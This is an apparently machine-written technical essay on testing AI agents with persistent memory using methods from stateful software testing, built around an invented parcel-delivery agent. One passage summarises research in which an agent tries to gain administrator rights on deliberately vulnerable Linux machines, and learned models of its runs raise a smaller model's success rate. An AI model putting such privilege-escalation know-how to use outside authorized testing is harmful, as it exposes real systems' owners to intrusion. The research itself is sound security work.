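# Testing AI agents that have persistent memory with methods from stateful software testing

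## How agents remember, and how stateful software is tested

An AI agent is a language model that surrounding code runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and act over several steps. Many agents also have persistent memory, which is information that the agent stores outside the model and can use in later sessions. With persistent memory, a customer-service agent can arrange a delivery to a returning customer without asking for the address again, and a coding agent can follow a repository's conventions for weeks. Memory also makes an agent harder to test, because the agent's behaviour then depends on its history, meaning the ordered sequence of messages, tool results, memory writes and session ends. A request that succeeds after one history can fail after another.

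Databases, file systems and network protocols are also stateful, meaning that their behaviour depends on earlier operations. Over several decades, engineers have developed ways to test such programs. They generate sequences of operations, restore saved states, replay recorded runs, cut failing sequences down to the steps needed to reproduce the failure, and measure which sequences a test suite covers. Many of these methods assume exact data and repeatable behaviour, and an agent that stores its memory as free text and searches it by similarity meets only some of these assumptions.

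*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works, contrasts agents that have persistent memory with episodic ones, which discard everything when a task ends. The designer of an episodic agent can consider each task separately and expect the agent to behave well if the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorized. That reasoning fails when a note saved in March can affect a purchase in June. The survey also counts permissions, cached credentials, lists of open commitments and rules for when to act unprompted as state, since all of them survive a session and can affect the next one. State in this broad sense is everything left over from an agent's history that can affect what it does next. Memory is the part that researchers have studied most.

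### From message to memory and back

In most memory agents, the model stays the same from one session to the next. For each reply it reads a context window, a limited stretch of text that the surrounding code fills with instructions, the recent conversation, tool results and any entries from memory. A new session starts with a fresh window, so anything the agent needs from the old one must already be in the memory store.

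Extraction is the step that determines what a memory system keeps from a message and in what form. In *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues compared 12 memory systems and found that their extraction designs vary widely. Some systems append the raw conversation. Mem0, a popular memory layer, has a language model write short standalone facts, such as that the user is vegetarian. Zep, which keeps a graph, turns conversation into typed links, for example a LIVES_IN link from a person to a city. The form matters because no later step can recover what extraction drops. Zhou and colleagues varied only the form of the stored text in a system called LightMem and tested it on questions from the LongMemEval benchmark. When the system kept the user's own words, 26.0% of its answers contained the expected string, compared with 11.7% when it kept a summary of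 each session.

The store may be a vector database, a graph database, a relational database or a mixture. A vector database keeps each entry with an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. To choose which entries to show the model (retrieval), the code computes an embedding for the current request, ranks the entries by their similarity to it, and copies the k most similar (the "top-k") into the context window. A conventional database query for a customer's current address returns the row that meets the condition, or nothing, but a similarity search in its basic form returns the k nearest entries whether or not any of them answers the question. Similarity also doesn't indicate which of two addresses is newer. Answer quality can also fall when the evidence lies further back in the conversation. With plain embedding search on another benchmark,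 LoCoMo, Zhou and colleagues saw F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, drop from 37.1 to 7.4 as that distance grew.

Maintenance covers later updates, merges and deletions. In the design that *Mem0* (2025) describes, the system fetches existing entries that resemble a new fact and gives them, with the fact, to a language model, which chooses ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NOOP (no change). Zep keeps an outdated link but marks it as invalid and dates it. Other systems drop the oldest or least-used entries when they reach a size limit. These policies differ widely in how well they handle changed facts. On LongMemEval's questions about updated facts, the expected string appeared in 44.4% of Zep's answers, 15.6% of Mem0's and 6.7% of those from the weakest of the 11 systems compared. It appeared in 20.0% of answers when the model was given the whole history and no memory system. All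 of these figures come from question answering over finished chat histories; the systems took no actions.

Finally, the model has to use the information it is given. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), Fan, Liu and colleagues bypassed retrieval by giving the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash exactly the sessions that held the evidence. It still failed 36 of 306 questions. Judge models from two families agreed that in 16 of these failures it had relied on a stale or incomplete version of a fact, even though the current version was in its context window. Human annotators put fewer failures in this category, so 16 is closer to an upper bound than a best estimate.

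### A parcel for Leeds

Consider an invented delivery agent with a memory of this kind. One customer's dealings with it consist of eight events.

| | Event | What is true of the customer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer gives an address in Leeds | Address: Leeds |
| 2 | Asks about opening hours | No change |
| 3 | Says they are vegetarian | Address: Leeds. Diet: vegetarian |
| 4 | Gives a new address in York | Address: York. Diet: vegetarian |
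| 5 | Asks about a refund | No change |
| 6 | Says their sister still lives in Leeds | As before, and the sister's city: Leeds |
| 7 | The session ends | No change |
| 8 | Asks for a parcel to be sent to their address | No change; the parcel should go to York |

The agent sends the parcel to Leeds.

Any of several steps could have caused that outcome. Extraction may have missed the York address. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in manual tests in August 2024, Coze, a commercial assistant, often failed to record information that users gave indirectly, and ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as a chat went on. Maintenance may have added York beside Leeds and kept both entries. Or it may have replaced Leeds with York at event 4 and then, at event 6, treated "still lives in Leeds" as a correction to the customer's own address. Retrieval may have ranked the two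 Leeds entries above the York one, so that York fell outside the top k. Or all three entries may have reached the model, and it used the wrong one.

The mistake also surfaces late. If maintenance went wrong at event 4, the agent's next replies would look normal, since neither the refund question nor the remark about the sister requires the address. Events that look irrelevant may matter too, because the context window has only k places for stored entries. With a small k, even the note about the customer's diet could push out the York address.

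### Tests that a program writes

A state machine describes a system by the states it can be in, the inputs it accepts, the transition each input causes, and the output that results. A system in state s that receives input i moves to state δ(s, i) and produces output λ(s, i). Since δ and λ depend only on s and i, two copies of the system in the same state will produce the same outputs for the same future inputs, even if they reached that state in different ways.

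Hughes, in *Testing the Hard Stuff and Staying Sane*, illustrates this with a circular buffer, a queue of limited size. The operation *put* adds a number at the end and *get* removes the oldest. Hughes is one of the original authors of QuickCheck, a tool for property-based testing, in which the tester states a general rule and the tool searches for inputs that break it. For a stateful system the tool has to search for sequences, and it needs several things from the tester:

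- the operations, here *put* and *get*;
- a reference model, a simple program that tracks what the real system should contain, here an ordinary list;
- for each operation, a precondition, which fixes when the operation may run (*get* needs a buffer that is not empty), and a rule for how it changes the model (*get* drops the first element of the list);
- a postcondition, which fixes what the real system must return (*get* must return the element that was first in the list).

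The tool then picks operations whose preconditions hold, fills in random arguments, runs each operation on both the real system and the model, and checks the postcondition after every step. For the sequence *put* 1, *put* 2, *get*, *put* 3, *get*, the model's list starts empty and becomes [1], [1, 2], [2], [2, 3] and finally [3], and the two *get* calls must return 1 and 2. If a check fails, the tool shrinks the sequence by removing operations and simplifying arguments as long as the failure remains. A classic algorithm for this is ddmin.

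*Stateful tests*, a documentation page for the Python testing library Hypothesis, gives a fuller example. It tests a small on-disk database that keeps a set of values under each key, and its reference model is a Python dictionary that holds the same sets in memory. Two of the test's operations only add generated keys and values to pools. The others draw from those pools, so a generated test is likely to save and delete under the same key, which would seldom happen with fresh random keys. *Save* and *delete* act on both the database and the dictionary, and a comparison step checks the database's values under a key against the dictionary's. By default, Hypothesis generates 100 such tests of up to 50 steps each.

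The test passes. The documentation then causes a failure on purpose by disabling the line in *delete* that removes the value from the dictionary. Hypothesis reports a program of five operations: make a key, make a value, save the value under the key, delete it, compare. It has shrunk both the key and the value to the empty byte string. The database correctly returns an empty set, but the dictionary still holds one value, so the fault is in the reference model, not the database. A mismatch shows only that the two disagree, not which is wrong. This matters when testing an agent, because somebody has to decide what a remark about a sister in Leeds should do to the customer's record before any program can check it.

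Operations also depend on one another. Well-Typed, a Haskell consultancy, gives the example of a mock file system that should behave exactly like the real one. If shrinking removes the call that opens a file, it must also remove every later write to that file, or the shorter test makes no sense. The tool therefore checks the preconditions again after each cut. It also generates the whole sequence before running any of it, because nobody can repeat or shrink a test that depends on values from the run itself. This rule is hard to follow in a conversation. If the delivery agent replies to event 8 by asking which address the customer means, a script with no answer to that question cannot continue.

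Hughes argues for generating tests because features combine in too many ways for anyone to write all the tests by hand. Testing n features one at a time, with three or four tests each, takes a number of tests proportional to n. Testing pairs of features takes on the order of n² tests, and testing triples takes n³. The delivery agent's eight events form 56 ordered pairs and 336 ordered triples. If the parcel goes astray only when five of them (the two addresses, the sister, the session end and the request) occur in that order, the failing sequence is one of 6,720 ordered selections of five, before any variation in wording.

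If bugs in combinations always took long, intricate sequences of calls to trigger, random generation would rarely find them either, and the counting would matter less. Hughes's best evidence that many need only short sequences comes from dets, a file store underneath Erlang's database Mnesia. The payments company Klarna had been getting corrupted files every other month for a year. More than six weeks of work had not found the cause, which was suspected to involve files over a gigabyte. A QuickCheck specification of under 100 lines, for more than 6,000 lines of dets code, reproduced the errors with five or six calls on a database with one record, and programmers fixed each bug within a day. These were race conditions, in which calls that run at the same time interfere, so the parallel with a delivery agent is loose. Experiments would have to show whether memory failures in agents can be reproduced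 in as few steps, but the failure in the parcel example may depend on k and on unrelated entries, which suggests that some cannot.

### The delivery agent as a state machine

The right-hand column of the table of events is a reference model, which in code would be a dictionary with entries for the customer's address, diet and sister's city. Each event becomes an operation. Giving a *new* address has the precondition that an earlier one exists, and it overwrites the dictionary's entry. Asking for a parcel has the postcondition that the destination equals the address in the dictionary. A generator can then drop, repeat and reorder events thousands of times, and the dictionary supplies the right destination for each sequence. Each sequence needs a known starting point, either an empty store or a snapshot (a saved copy of a state from which execution can restart).

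A tester can also test the memory store directly. *Uni-Mem* (2026) presents a trained memory manager for agents, with tools to search, create, update and delete records. These tools map directly onto the operations in the Hypothesis example. Creating a record must yield an ID and the supplied text, updating it must replace the text and keep the ID, and deleting it must remove it from the store. The tester can check all of this exactly against a dictionary. Search cannot be checked in the same way, because the search tool returns whatever records match the query in meaning, possibly none, and a dictionary does not define how close a match has to be.

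So conventional stateful testing works for most of the store without changes. It becomes harder when the tester sends the agent messages instead of calling the store's operations directly. In the Hypothesis test, calling *delete* runs the delete operation. When a customer writes "I've moved to York", a language model reads the sentence and chooses an operation, and it may choose a different one on the next run. The tester can still use the precondition, the reference model and the postcondition, but no longer controls which operation runs, so the same sequence of messages is not guaranteed to lead to the same state.

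### Benchmarks with chosen histories

Most published tests of agent memory are benchmarks. Researchers prepare a set of histories and questions and give every system the same set, instead of generating sequences in this way.

LoCoMo is among the most cited. In *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2024), Maharana, Lee and colleagues had language models write long dialogues from invented personas and timelines of events, then had human annotators correct them. The dialogues average 600 turns and span up to 32 sessions. *MemMark* (2026), which uses LoCoMo, reports that the public version has ten conversations and 1,986 questions. LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history. Wu and colleagues built each history by placing the sessions that contain the evidence among unrelated ones. In the shorter standard version, the histories run up to about 115,000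 tokens (words or parts of words). Some questions concern facts that changed along the way, like the customer's address. Wu and colleagues chose simulated filler sessions that don't conflict with the evidence. This keeps the answer key correct, but it probably also excludes confusing near-misses like the one in event 6.

Both benchmarks score answers, but the delivery agent's failure is an action. STATE-Bench comes closer to testing for that kind of failure. Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench* describes 450 tasks in customer support, travel and shopping, each with a database already filled with bookings or orders and a customer simulated by a language model. For tasks that change the database, a program compares its final state with the correct one, which is the check the parcel example needs. Each task runs five times. The published baseline is GPT-5.1 without memory, which completed only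 about 30% of travel tasks on all five runs. That figure measures how inconsistent a tool-using agent can be on identical tasks, but it doesn't measure what memory would add. *DolphinBench* (2026) also scores simulated actions, and it checks that its tasks depend on memory by running an agent on each one twice. The agent must succeed when given the relevant history and fail without it.

A fixed set of histories makes systems easy to compare and lets anyone rerun the test, but mistakes in the set persist until someone checks it. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) checked 1,540 of the benchmark's questions and found 99 wrong answers in the key. It also found that the language model that graded responses accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong ones. One remedy is to write the facts before the conversation, so that a program can work out the answers. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026)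 did this for six simulated users and found that the ranking of memory systems changed with the length of the history. A system that keeps a compact summary of limited size led after three weeks, but its recall of early content fell from 96% to 72% by week nine, while a graph-based system rose to 90%. Testing only the three-week history would have led to choosing the wrong system for a long-lived assistant.

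Fan and colleagues come closest to a reference model. Each scenario in their benchmark, StateMemBench, begins as a short program of typed operations such as updates, exceptions and retractions. A deterministic evaluator runs the program to compute the right answer before a language model turns the program into dialogue. The scoring separates outdated answers from those that are wrong in other ways. Some scenarios test for the opposite error, discarding an old value that still holds. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best existing approach they tried gave the current value in 20.5% of cases, and their own memory method did so in 36.3%.

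Everything needed for a stateful property-based test is present there except the search. The 234 scenarios are fixed, and a system that handles all of them may still fail on a similar one outside the set, such as the same eight events with the sister's remark moved ahead of the new address. In *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) criticize memory evaluation in general for the same reason, since it still relies on predefined histories with questions at fixed points. Their tool starts from LoCoMo and LongMemEval histories, then changes either the question or the stored memory and observes how the system responds. It found dozens of distinct failures in each of four real memory systems.

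## What counts as the same state when memory is free text

Stateful testing depends on recognizing when two states are the same. A tester who restores a saved state has to know that the copy matches the original, and a tool that explores many histories can save work by skipping states it has already visited. This is easy with Hughes's circular buffer. Two buffers may hold 2 and 3 at different positions in their internal arrays, but no sequence of *put* and *get* can reveal the difference, so a tester can treat them as one state. One agent memory might contain "Address: York" and another "Moved from Leeds to York". Whether those count as the same state depends on what the customer may say next.

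### What an agent's state contains

*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) writes the output of a memory agent at step t as

y_t ~ f_θ( φ(o_t, s_t) ⊕ ψ(M_t; q_t) )

Here o_t is the new observation, M_t is the memory store, and ψ retrieves entries from the store for the query q_t. The code combines them (⊕) and passes the result to the model f, whose weights θ stay fixed. An entry therefore has no effect on a reply unless some query retrieves it. s_t covers everything else about the agent, and a tester who wants to restart or compare agents has to list what it includes.

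| Part of the state | In the delivery agent | How a difference can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Instructions and the messages of this session | "Send it there" refers to an earlier message |
| Stored entries | Notes on addresses, diet and sister, with dates and links | Without the York note, the parcel goes to Leeds |
| Search index | Embeddings and the structure for searching them | A rebuilt index may return the same notes in another order |
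| Tool environment | Orders database, files | The parcel may already be on its way |
| Process state | Random-number position, caches, unfinished background jobs | A note may still be waiting for the code to save it |
| Clock | Today's date | "Next Tuesday" changes its meaning, and old notes expire |
| Model and settings | Versions of the language model and the embedding model | The same context can produce a different reply |
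| Outside services | The courier's live system | Its answers can change between runs |

Even the stored entries may be in several places. Cognee, one of the memory systems that Zhou and colleagues examined, uses a graph database, a vector database and a relational one, so a copy of any one is incomplete. A tester also can't copy a courier's live system, and has to simulate it or hold its answers fixed.

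### Three tests of sameness

The strictest test is *byte identity*, which requires every part of the state to match bit for bit. If outside services also respond the same way, two agents that pass it have the same chance of producing any given reply. But separately built states almost never pass. If the eight events of the parcel example run twice, the notes get new record IDs and timestamps, so the stores differ even when the wording is the same. Comparing only the stores can also mislead, because agents with identical stores may have different clocks or model versions.

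*Retrieval identity* takes less work to check. The tester runs a fixed list of queries against both stores and compares the text of the top k entries, ignoring IDs and timestamps. However, the result holds only for those queries, and only until the next write. Because Mem0 looks up similar entries before it stores a new fact, an entry that none of the test queries retrieves may still determine how the next message changes the store.

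*Behavioural identity* is closest to what testers want to know. It requires both agents to produce the same outputs for every continuation, or to produce them with the same probabilities if behaviour varies between runs. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of it for the outputs a task requires. Let F(x, u) be the correct output after history x and future inputs u. Two histories x and x′ are *continuation-equivalent* if F(x, u) = F(x′, u) for every u the task allows.

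Replacing F with the agent's real outputs groups the same histories a second way, and some bugs show up as differences between the two groupings. If two histories require different destinations but leave the agent in the same state, the agent will get at least one of them wrong. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, call a failure to separate such histories a distinction error. The opposite failure, treating two histories differently when they lead to the same true state, is a compression error.

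Three possible memories for the delivery agent show how the tests come apart.

| Store | Entries |
|---|---|
| A | "Address: York." "Sister lives in Leeds." |
| B | "Moved from Leeds to York." "Their sister is still in Leeds." |
| C | "Address: York." |

If the customer asks for a parcel, a competent agent with any of these stores ships it to York. If the customer next asks for a parcel to be sent to their sister, an agent with store C has to ask where she lives, while an agent with store A does not. An agent with store B behaves the same as one with store A for both requests, although the two stores have no sentence in common and would fail both of the other tests. Their behavior differs only if the customer writes "I've moved back to my old place", which an agent can act on with store B but not with store A. The dictionary used as the reference model has the same gap as store A, since it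 holds only the current address. A tester who adds moving back to the list of operations must also add the previous address to the dictionary.

Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either. In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that plays ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. They saved the context before a decision and measured the model's preference for each type of action with and without a hint from memory. In one case the agent had to look at an alarm clock under a lamp, and the right first move was to go to the desk. Without a hint, the probability of a "go to" action was 0.835. A hint that described going to the desk as the successful action raised it to 0.995, while one that described the agent as already at the desk lowered it to 0.148. Both hints mention the desk, the alarm clock and successful navigation, so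 a similarity search could easily rank them close together.

In Yin and colleagues' experiment, most of the 2,785 candidate memories barely changed the model's preference, but they measured only the verb of the next action. A memory that has no effect on this action may change a later one, so the result doesn't show that states differing only in such memories can be merged.

Vafa and colleagues show that two different states can allow the same next moves and differ only later. In their variant of Connect-4, players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column has room. Any two boards without a full column therefore allow the same next moves. For one pair of boards, a sequence of four moves is enough to tell them apart, yet about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves fail to do so. Transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan almost always predicted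 a valid next turn, but the street map implied by their predictions was incoherent, and their routes broke down after detours. These models had no tools or stored memory, but a tester who compares two agent states with a single request could miss a difference in the same way. For an open-ended agent, a finite set of requests can reveal a difference between two states but cannot confirm that they lead to identical behaviour.

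A language model can also judge sameness from the text alone. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) prompts a model to treat two stored procedures as the same only if either could replace the other without losing a required step. Procedures that differ in the order of steps or in the stopping condition count as different. This rule is close to the behavioural definition, but the judge applies it without running the agent with either procedure.

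### Does unlimited text defeat state-machine methods?

A sceptic could argue that state-machine methods cannot work on agents with free-text memory, because the methods need a finite number of possible states and free text, which has no fixed length, allows infinitely many.

The first premise is true if every different text counts as a different state. But a light switch also has unlimited possible histories, since someone can flip it any number of times, and it still has only two states. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) sets out, makes this precise. For a given set of accepted input sequences, two input sequences belong to the same class if, whatever continuation is added to both, the results are either both accepted or both rejected. A finite automaton can recognize the set exactly when the number of classes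 is finite.

For an agent, the number of classes depends on which requests can follow. Mehrotra and colleagues include these requests in what they call the workload contract. In their example, a coding agent has explored a repository in six ways while looking for a time-zone bug. It must then name the file to edit and choose between a date with a time zone and one without. To count the classes, they list the correct answers after each history and count the distinct lists. The six histories give four distinct lists, so log₂ 4 = 2 bits are enough to carry forward, however long the logs are.

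The delivery agent works the same way. Suppose the customer lives in Leeds or York and may have mentioned a sister in Leeds. If the only later request is to send the customer a parcel, there are two classes. If the customer may also ask to send the sister a parcel, there are four. But if the customer may ask the agent to repeat their first message word for word, each possible first message is its own class, and without a length limit there are infinitely many. So the first premise holds for a fully open-ended assistant but not for one with narrow duties.

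The number of states can be finite but still far too large to list. In one of Mehrotra and colleagues' test tasks, the model adds a new number to two of its last 16 answers. It learns which two only at that step, so it must remember all 16. Each answer has 10,000 possible values, so the model must be able to distinguish 10⁶⁴ states. To find the largest number in a list, by contrast, it needs to remember only one value.

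Losing such distinctions causes errors. In a store-and-recall task, Mehrotra and colleagues limited which earlier results four models could see. On the affected steps, accuracy was 11.3% with nothing added, 0% with an irrelevant value of the same length added, and 100% with the missing result restored. Their test code controlled what the models could see, so the experiment isolates the effect of missing information but doesn't show how often real memory systems lose it.

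The sceptic's second premise holds for only some methods. It holds for standard model checking, which examines the paths through a model of a system for violations of a rule. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes finite models in which each state represents an agent's task state, memory and tool calls, with labels such as *authenticated* or *budget_exceeded*. The W-method, which derives a test suite from a state machine, also needs a limit on the number of states. But the Hypothesis test of an on-disk database worked without such a limit or a list of possible states. Restoring a snapshot and replaying a log don't require a list either.

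For methods that do need a finite set, the usual answer is to use an abstraction, which is a rule that maps many detailed states or events to one label. This works only if the labels keep the distinctions the test depends on. A rule that labels every state "running" produces a finite set, but its single label can't be used to tell any two states apart.

### How an abstraction hides a bug

Suppose a tester labels each state of the delivery agent with the customer's current address according to the reference model. The label is "York" after event 5, the refund question, and still "York" after event 6, the remark about the sister. But if that remark made the agent overwrite York with Leeds in its memory, the agent will behave differently in the two states. A tool that stops exploring when a label repeats will stop at event 6, so it will never request a parcel from there and will miss the bug.

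Pasareanu, Pelanek and Visser describe the same trade-off for conventional programs in *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* (2007). Their method runs the real program but stores only an abstract version of each state it reaches. Every error it finds is real because the program did behave that way, but it can miss errors when two different states share an abstract version. The remedy is to add a predicate, a yes-or-no question about the state. For the delivery agent, "Has the customer mentioned anyone else's address?" would separate event 6 from event 5.

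Other methods err in the opposite direction, such as the one in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, where the abstract model includes everything the program can do and possibly more. Because the model omits no real behaviour, any rule about all paths that holds in the model also holds in the program. A violation in the model may be a false alarm, and the tool uses false alarms to decide which merged states to split. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) notes that computing which abstract states can follow another takes theorem proving. Testers have no comparable proof of what a language model will do with a page of notes, so they have to estimate the transitions from runs. The abstract model will then lack any behaviour that no run displayed, so a rule that holds in it may not hold for the agent.

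Estimated transitions are also misleading if the merged states behave differently. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) gives the condition that rules this out, called lumpability. Any two states with the same label must have the same probability of moving to a state with label z, for every label z. When the condition fails, the next label can depend on earlier events as well as the current label. In the parcel example, if half of the test histories mention the sister, the model may show that half of the parcels requested from the state "York" go astray. That figure is wrong for both of the merged states, since parcels requested from one never go astray and those requested from the other always do.

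Weaker conditions suit other purposes. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) searched for short summaries that could replace an agent's full history. They compared three requirements for a summary. The strictest keeps the agent's choice of actions close to what it would be with the full history. A looser one keeps only the success rate close. The loosest, which they chose, requires only that success not fall by more than a set amount. Each summary is the output of a small Python program that updates a record after every observation. These programs cut the model's input by up to 71% on ALFWorld and up to 57% on ScienceWorld, a text game of science experiments. Success changed by +1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3).

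This is decent evidence that long histories can have compact states, at least within a single game; the summaries carried nothing from one task to the next. The loosest requirement is too loose for testers because it constrains only average success. A summary may merge a history that leads to failure with one that leads to success, as long as the average doesn't drop. Testers need every test they plan to run to give the same verdict for all the histories merged into one state.

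### Finite models learned from recorded runs

A tester can learn labels and transitions from runs instead of writing them by hand. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) did this for HackingBuddyGPT, an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable Linux machines. They ran it 20 times on each of 12 machines, for up to 20 turns per run. A language model then proposed categories for the commands and their outputs, merged those with similar meanings, and gave each step a pair of labels. For example, it used the label EXPLOITABLE_SUDO when the output showed that the agent could run any command as administrator.

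An algorithm called Alergia then turned the labelled runs into a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability on each transition. It first arranges the runs in a tree, where two runs share a branch until their labels differ. It then merges points that have similar continuations. Two steps with the same label can remain separate states if different things tend to follow them, so the chain can keep some effects of earlier events.

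In the chain for one machine, the agent used the exploitable permission immediately after finding it in 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring, a pattern that would be hard to see in individual logs. But the chain for another machine has 57 states, and 20 runs of at most 20 turns contain at most 400 steps, or about seven per state. Many of its probabilities must therefore be rough, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues didn't measure how well the chains predict new runs. They did test whether the chains could help a smaller model, ministral-14b. When a chain suggested each next command, the model gained administrator rights in 23 of 60 runs, compared with 1 of 60 without hints. The setup also included checks for repetition and dead ends, which may explain part of the improvement.

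Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, measured the fit of their automata on 12 datasets, which include coding, web browsing, desktop use and customer service. A fixed rule reduces each message to one symbol, usually the name of a tool or the type of action, which gives alphabets of 6 to 42 symbols. All points in the traces with the same latest symbol become one state. Adding a start state gives automata with 7 to 43 states.

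Cho and colleagues built each automaton from 80% of the runs and replayed the rest. Replay fitness, the share of a run's symbols that the automaton can follow before it reaches a missing transition, was at least 0.997 on every dataset. On the eight labelled datasets of real runs, the automata rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of shuffled ones, so they don't simply accept everything. A single automaton built from four language models' runs on a customer-service benchmark could replay each model's runs completely, which suggests that the available tools and tasks shape the order of steps more than the choice of model does.

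Cho and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini predicted the next step more accurately when given the automaton's likely continuations than when given workflows extracted from successful runs. This held on all eight datasets they compared. On the web-browsing benchmark WebArena, for example, accuracy was 81.2% with the automaton and 65.5% with the workflows. The automaton's own predictions are nearly identical to those from a table of which symbol tends to follow which, so the result shows that very short context is useful for prediction.

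Failure was harder to predict. Cho and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random failing run as riskier than a random successful one, where 0.5 is chance. Replay fitness scored about 0.50, which means failing runs follow the same familiar transitions as successful ones. Classifiers with more detailed features from each state, such as message lengths and error rates, reached 0.94 on telecom support and 0.80 on coding runs by SWE-agent. The automaton's structure doesn't contain those features.

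Testers can check whether a set of state labels supports a Markov chain. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) group agent steps into states and compare two models, one that predicts the next state from the current state alone and one that also uses the state before it. If the earlier state improves prediction enough to justify the added complexity, the labels have merged states that behave differently. They also check whether the chain predicts how many steps runs take to succeed. On seven controlled sets of runs, the predicted share of runs that succeed by any given step was within 0.053 of the share in held-out runs. They have not yet tried the method on raw benchmark runs.

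This check doesn't go back far enough for an agent with persistent memory. The right destination at event 8 depends on event 4, and the failure may depend on event 6, but the step just before the request is only the end of a session.

### What action labels leave out

The delivery agent searches its memory and calls the courier tool whether it succeeds or fails. The city appears in the retrieved notes and the tool's arguments, but symbols made from tool names leave out both. An automaton like those of Cho and colleagues would therefore replay a successful run and a failed run equally well.

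More detailed labels help only if they record the right detail. The labels in *ATLAS* describe outputs as well as commands, and the same technique could label retrieved notes. But a label such as RETRIEVED_ADDRESS would be the same for an address in Leeds and one in York. Adding the city would separate them but require one label per city, and runs for a customer in Leeds would then add nothing to the estimates for a customer in York.

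A label can instead describe whether the retrieved address is the customer's latest one, an earlier one or someone else's, or whether the search returned no address. These four labels cover every city when retrieval returns at most one address. The parcel sent to Leeds would appear as a shipment after "earlier" or "someone else's". To assign the labels, a program needs the customer's latest address from a source other than the agent. The reference model supplies it in a generated test, but for a recorded conversation with a real customer, someone has to work it out from what the customer wrote.

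## Deciding whether the agent used its memory correctly

An oracle decides whether observed behaviour is correct. A generator can report only the failures its oracle detects, even if it runs thousands of histories overnight. Suppose the delivery agent should send a parcel to York. If the oracle accepts Leeds, running more histories won't expose the bug, and if it rejects York, a programmer may spend a day looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

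The oracle for Hughes's circular buffer is a single comparison, because each *get* has one right result. An agent can often respond correctly to a request in several ways. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, call correctness in agents "distributional rather than point-valued", since repeated runs can give different but equally acceptable responses. The delivery agent may send the parcel to York at once, or it may first ask the customer to confirm the address. Its oracle has to accept both responses and reject sending the parcel to Leeds.

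### A table of current facts

The dictionary that served as the delivery agent's reference model should have one entry for each person and attribute, such as the sister's city. Each entry should hold a list of values in the order the customer gave them, so the last value is the current one. Four rules cover the basic operations.

| Operation | Applies when | Change to the table | What the agent must do |
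|---|---|---|---|
| Write | The fact has no entry | Add an entry with the value | Nothing yet |
| Update | The fact has an entry | Add the new value to the end of its list | Use the new value from now on |
| Delete | The fact has an entry | Remove the entry and all its values | Stop using the fact |
| Ask | Always | None | Use the last value, or ask the customer if there is no entry |

After event 7, the customer's address entry holds Leeds and York, and the sister's entry holds Leeds. At event 8, the test code compares the last value of the address entry with the city in the agent's call to the courier tool. Both are short strings in known fields, so the comparison is exact and the wording of the agent's reply doesn't matter.

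If the agent asks where to send the parcel and the simulated customer answers "York", the agent can succeed without using its memory. A better scripted answer is "the address I gave you last". The tester should also count these confirmation questions, because an agent that asks every time would otherwise look reliable.

A correct table doesn't guarantee that a test can expose a mistake. For StateMemBench, Fan and colleagues wrote small programs that answer each question by a shortcut, such as taking the most recently mentioned value or the most frequent one. A scenario counts as a trap only if at least one shortcut gives a different answer from a full replay of the operations. In the parcel example, both shortcuts give Leeds, because the remark about the sister is the second mention of Leeds and the latest mention of any city. Without that remark, the latest city would be York, which is correct,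 so an agent that relies on recency would pass.

### Statements that don't fit the table

The four rules assume that every message states one definite fact about the present. Customers also write messages like these.

| Message | Difficulty | What the reference model would need |
|---|---|---|
| "We should be in Hull by June, I think" | The move is uncertain and in the future | A status for facts not yet accepted |
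| The customer's partner, on the same account, gives an address in Hull | Two speakers disagree | A rule for whose word counts |
| "I'm at my parents' in Hull until Friday" | The address is right today and wrong on Saturday | Start and end dates, and a clock |
| "I've moved in with my sister" | The message names no city | A link from the customer's address to the sister's |

In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose rules for several of these cases. They distinguish storing a statement from accepting it as a basis for action, which they call a "belief commit". MemTX, a layer between agents and a shared memory, holds each new record as tentative until it passes several checks. The writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source has an authority score of at least 0.9. The current time must fall within the record's validity interval. If the record conflicts with one that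 MemTX accepted after the writer began its work, MemTX rejects it as out of date. In other conflicts, MemTX favors the record whose source has more authority, and if the sources have equal authority, it sets the new record aside for the user to review. It also blocks irreversible tool calls, such as refunds, while certain records are still tentative.

A tester can build the same rules into a reference model. The check at event 8 then compares the agent's action with a set of permitted actions, which may include asking the customer. But the rules are policy choices. MemTX places users' own statements in the top authority band, so a statement that a customer qualifies with "I think" passes the confidence check however unsure the customer is. A shop might reasonably want such a statement to fail. If the tester and the agent's designer have chosen different policies, the test will report failures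 that are really disagreements about the specification.

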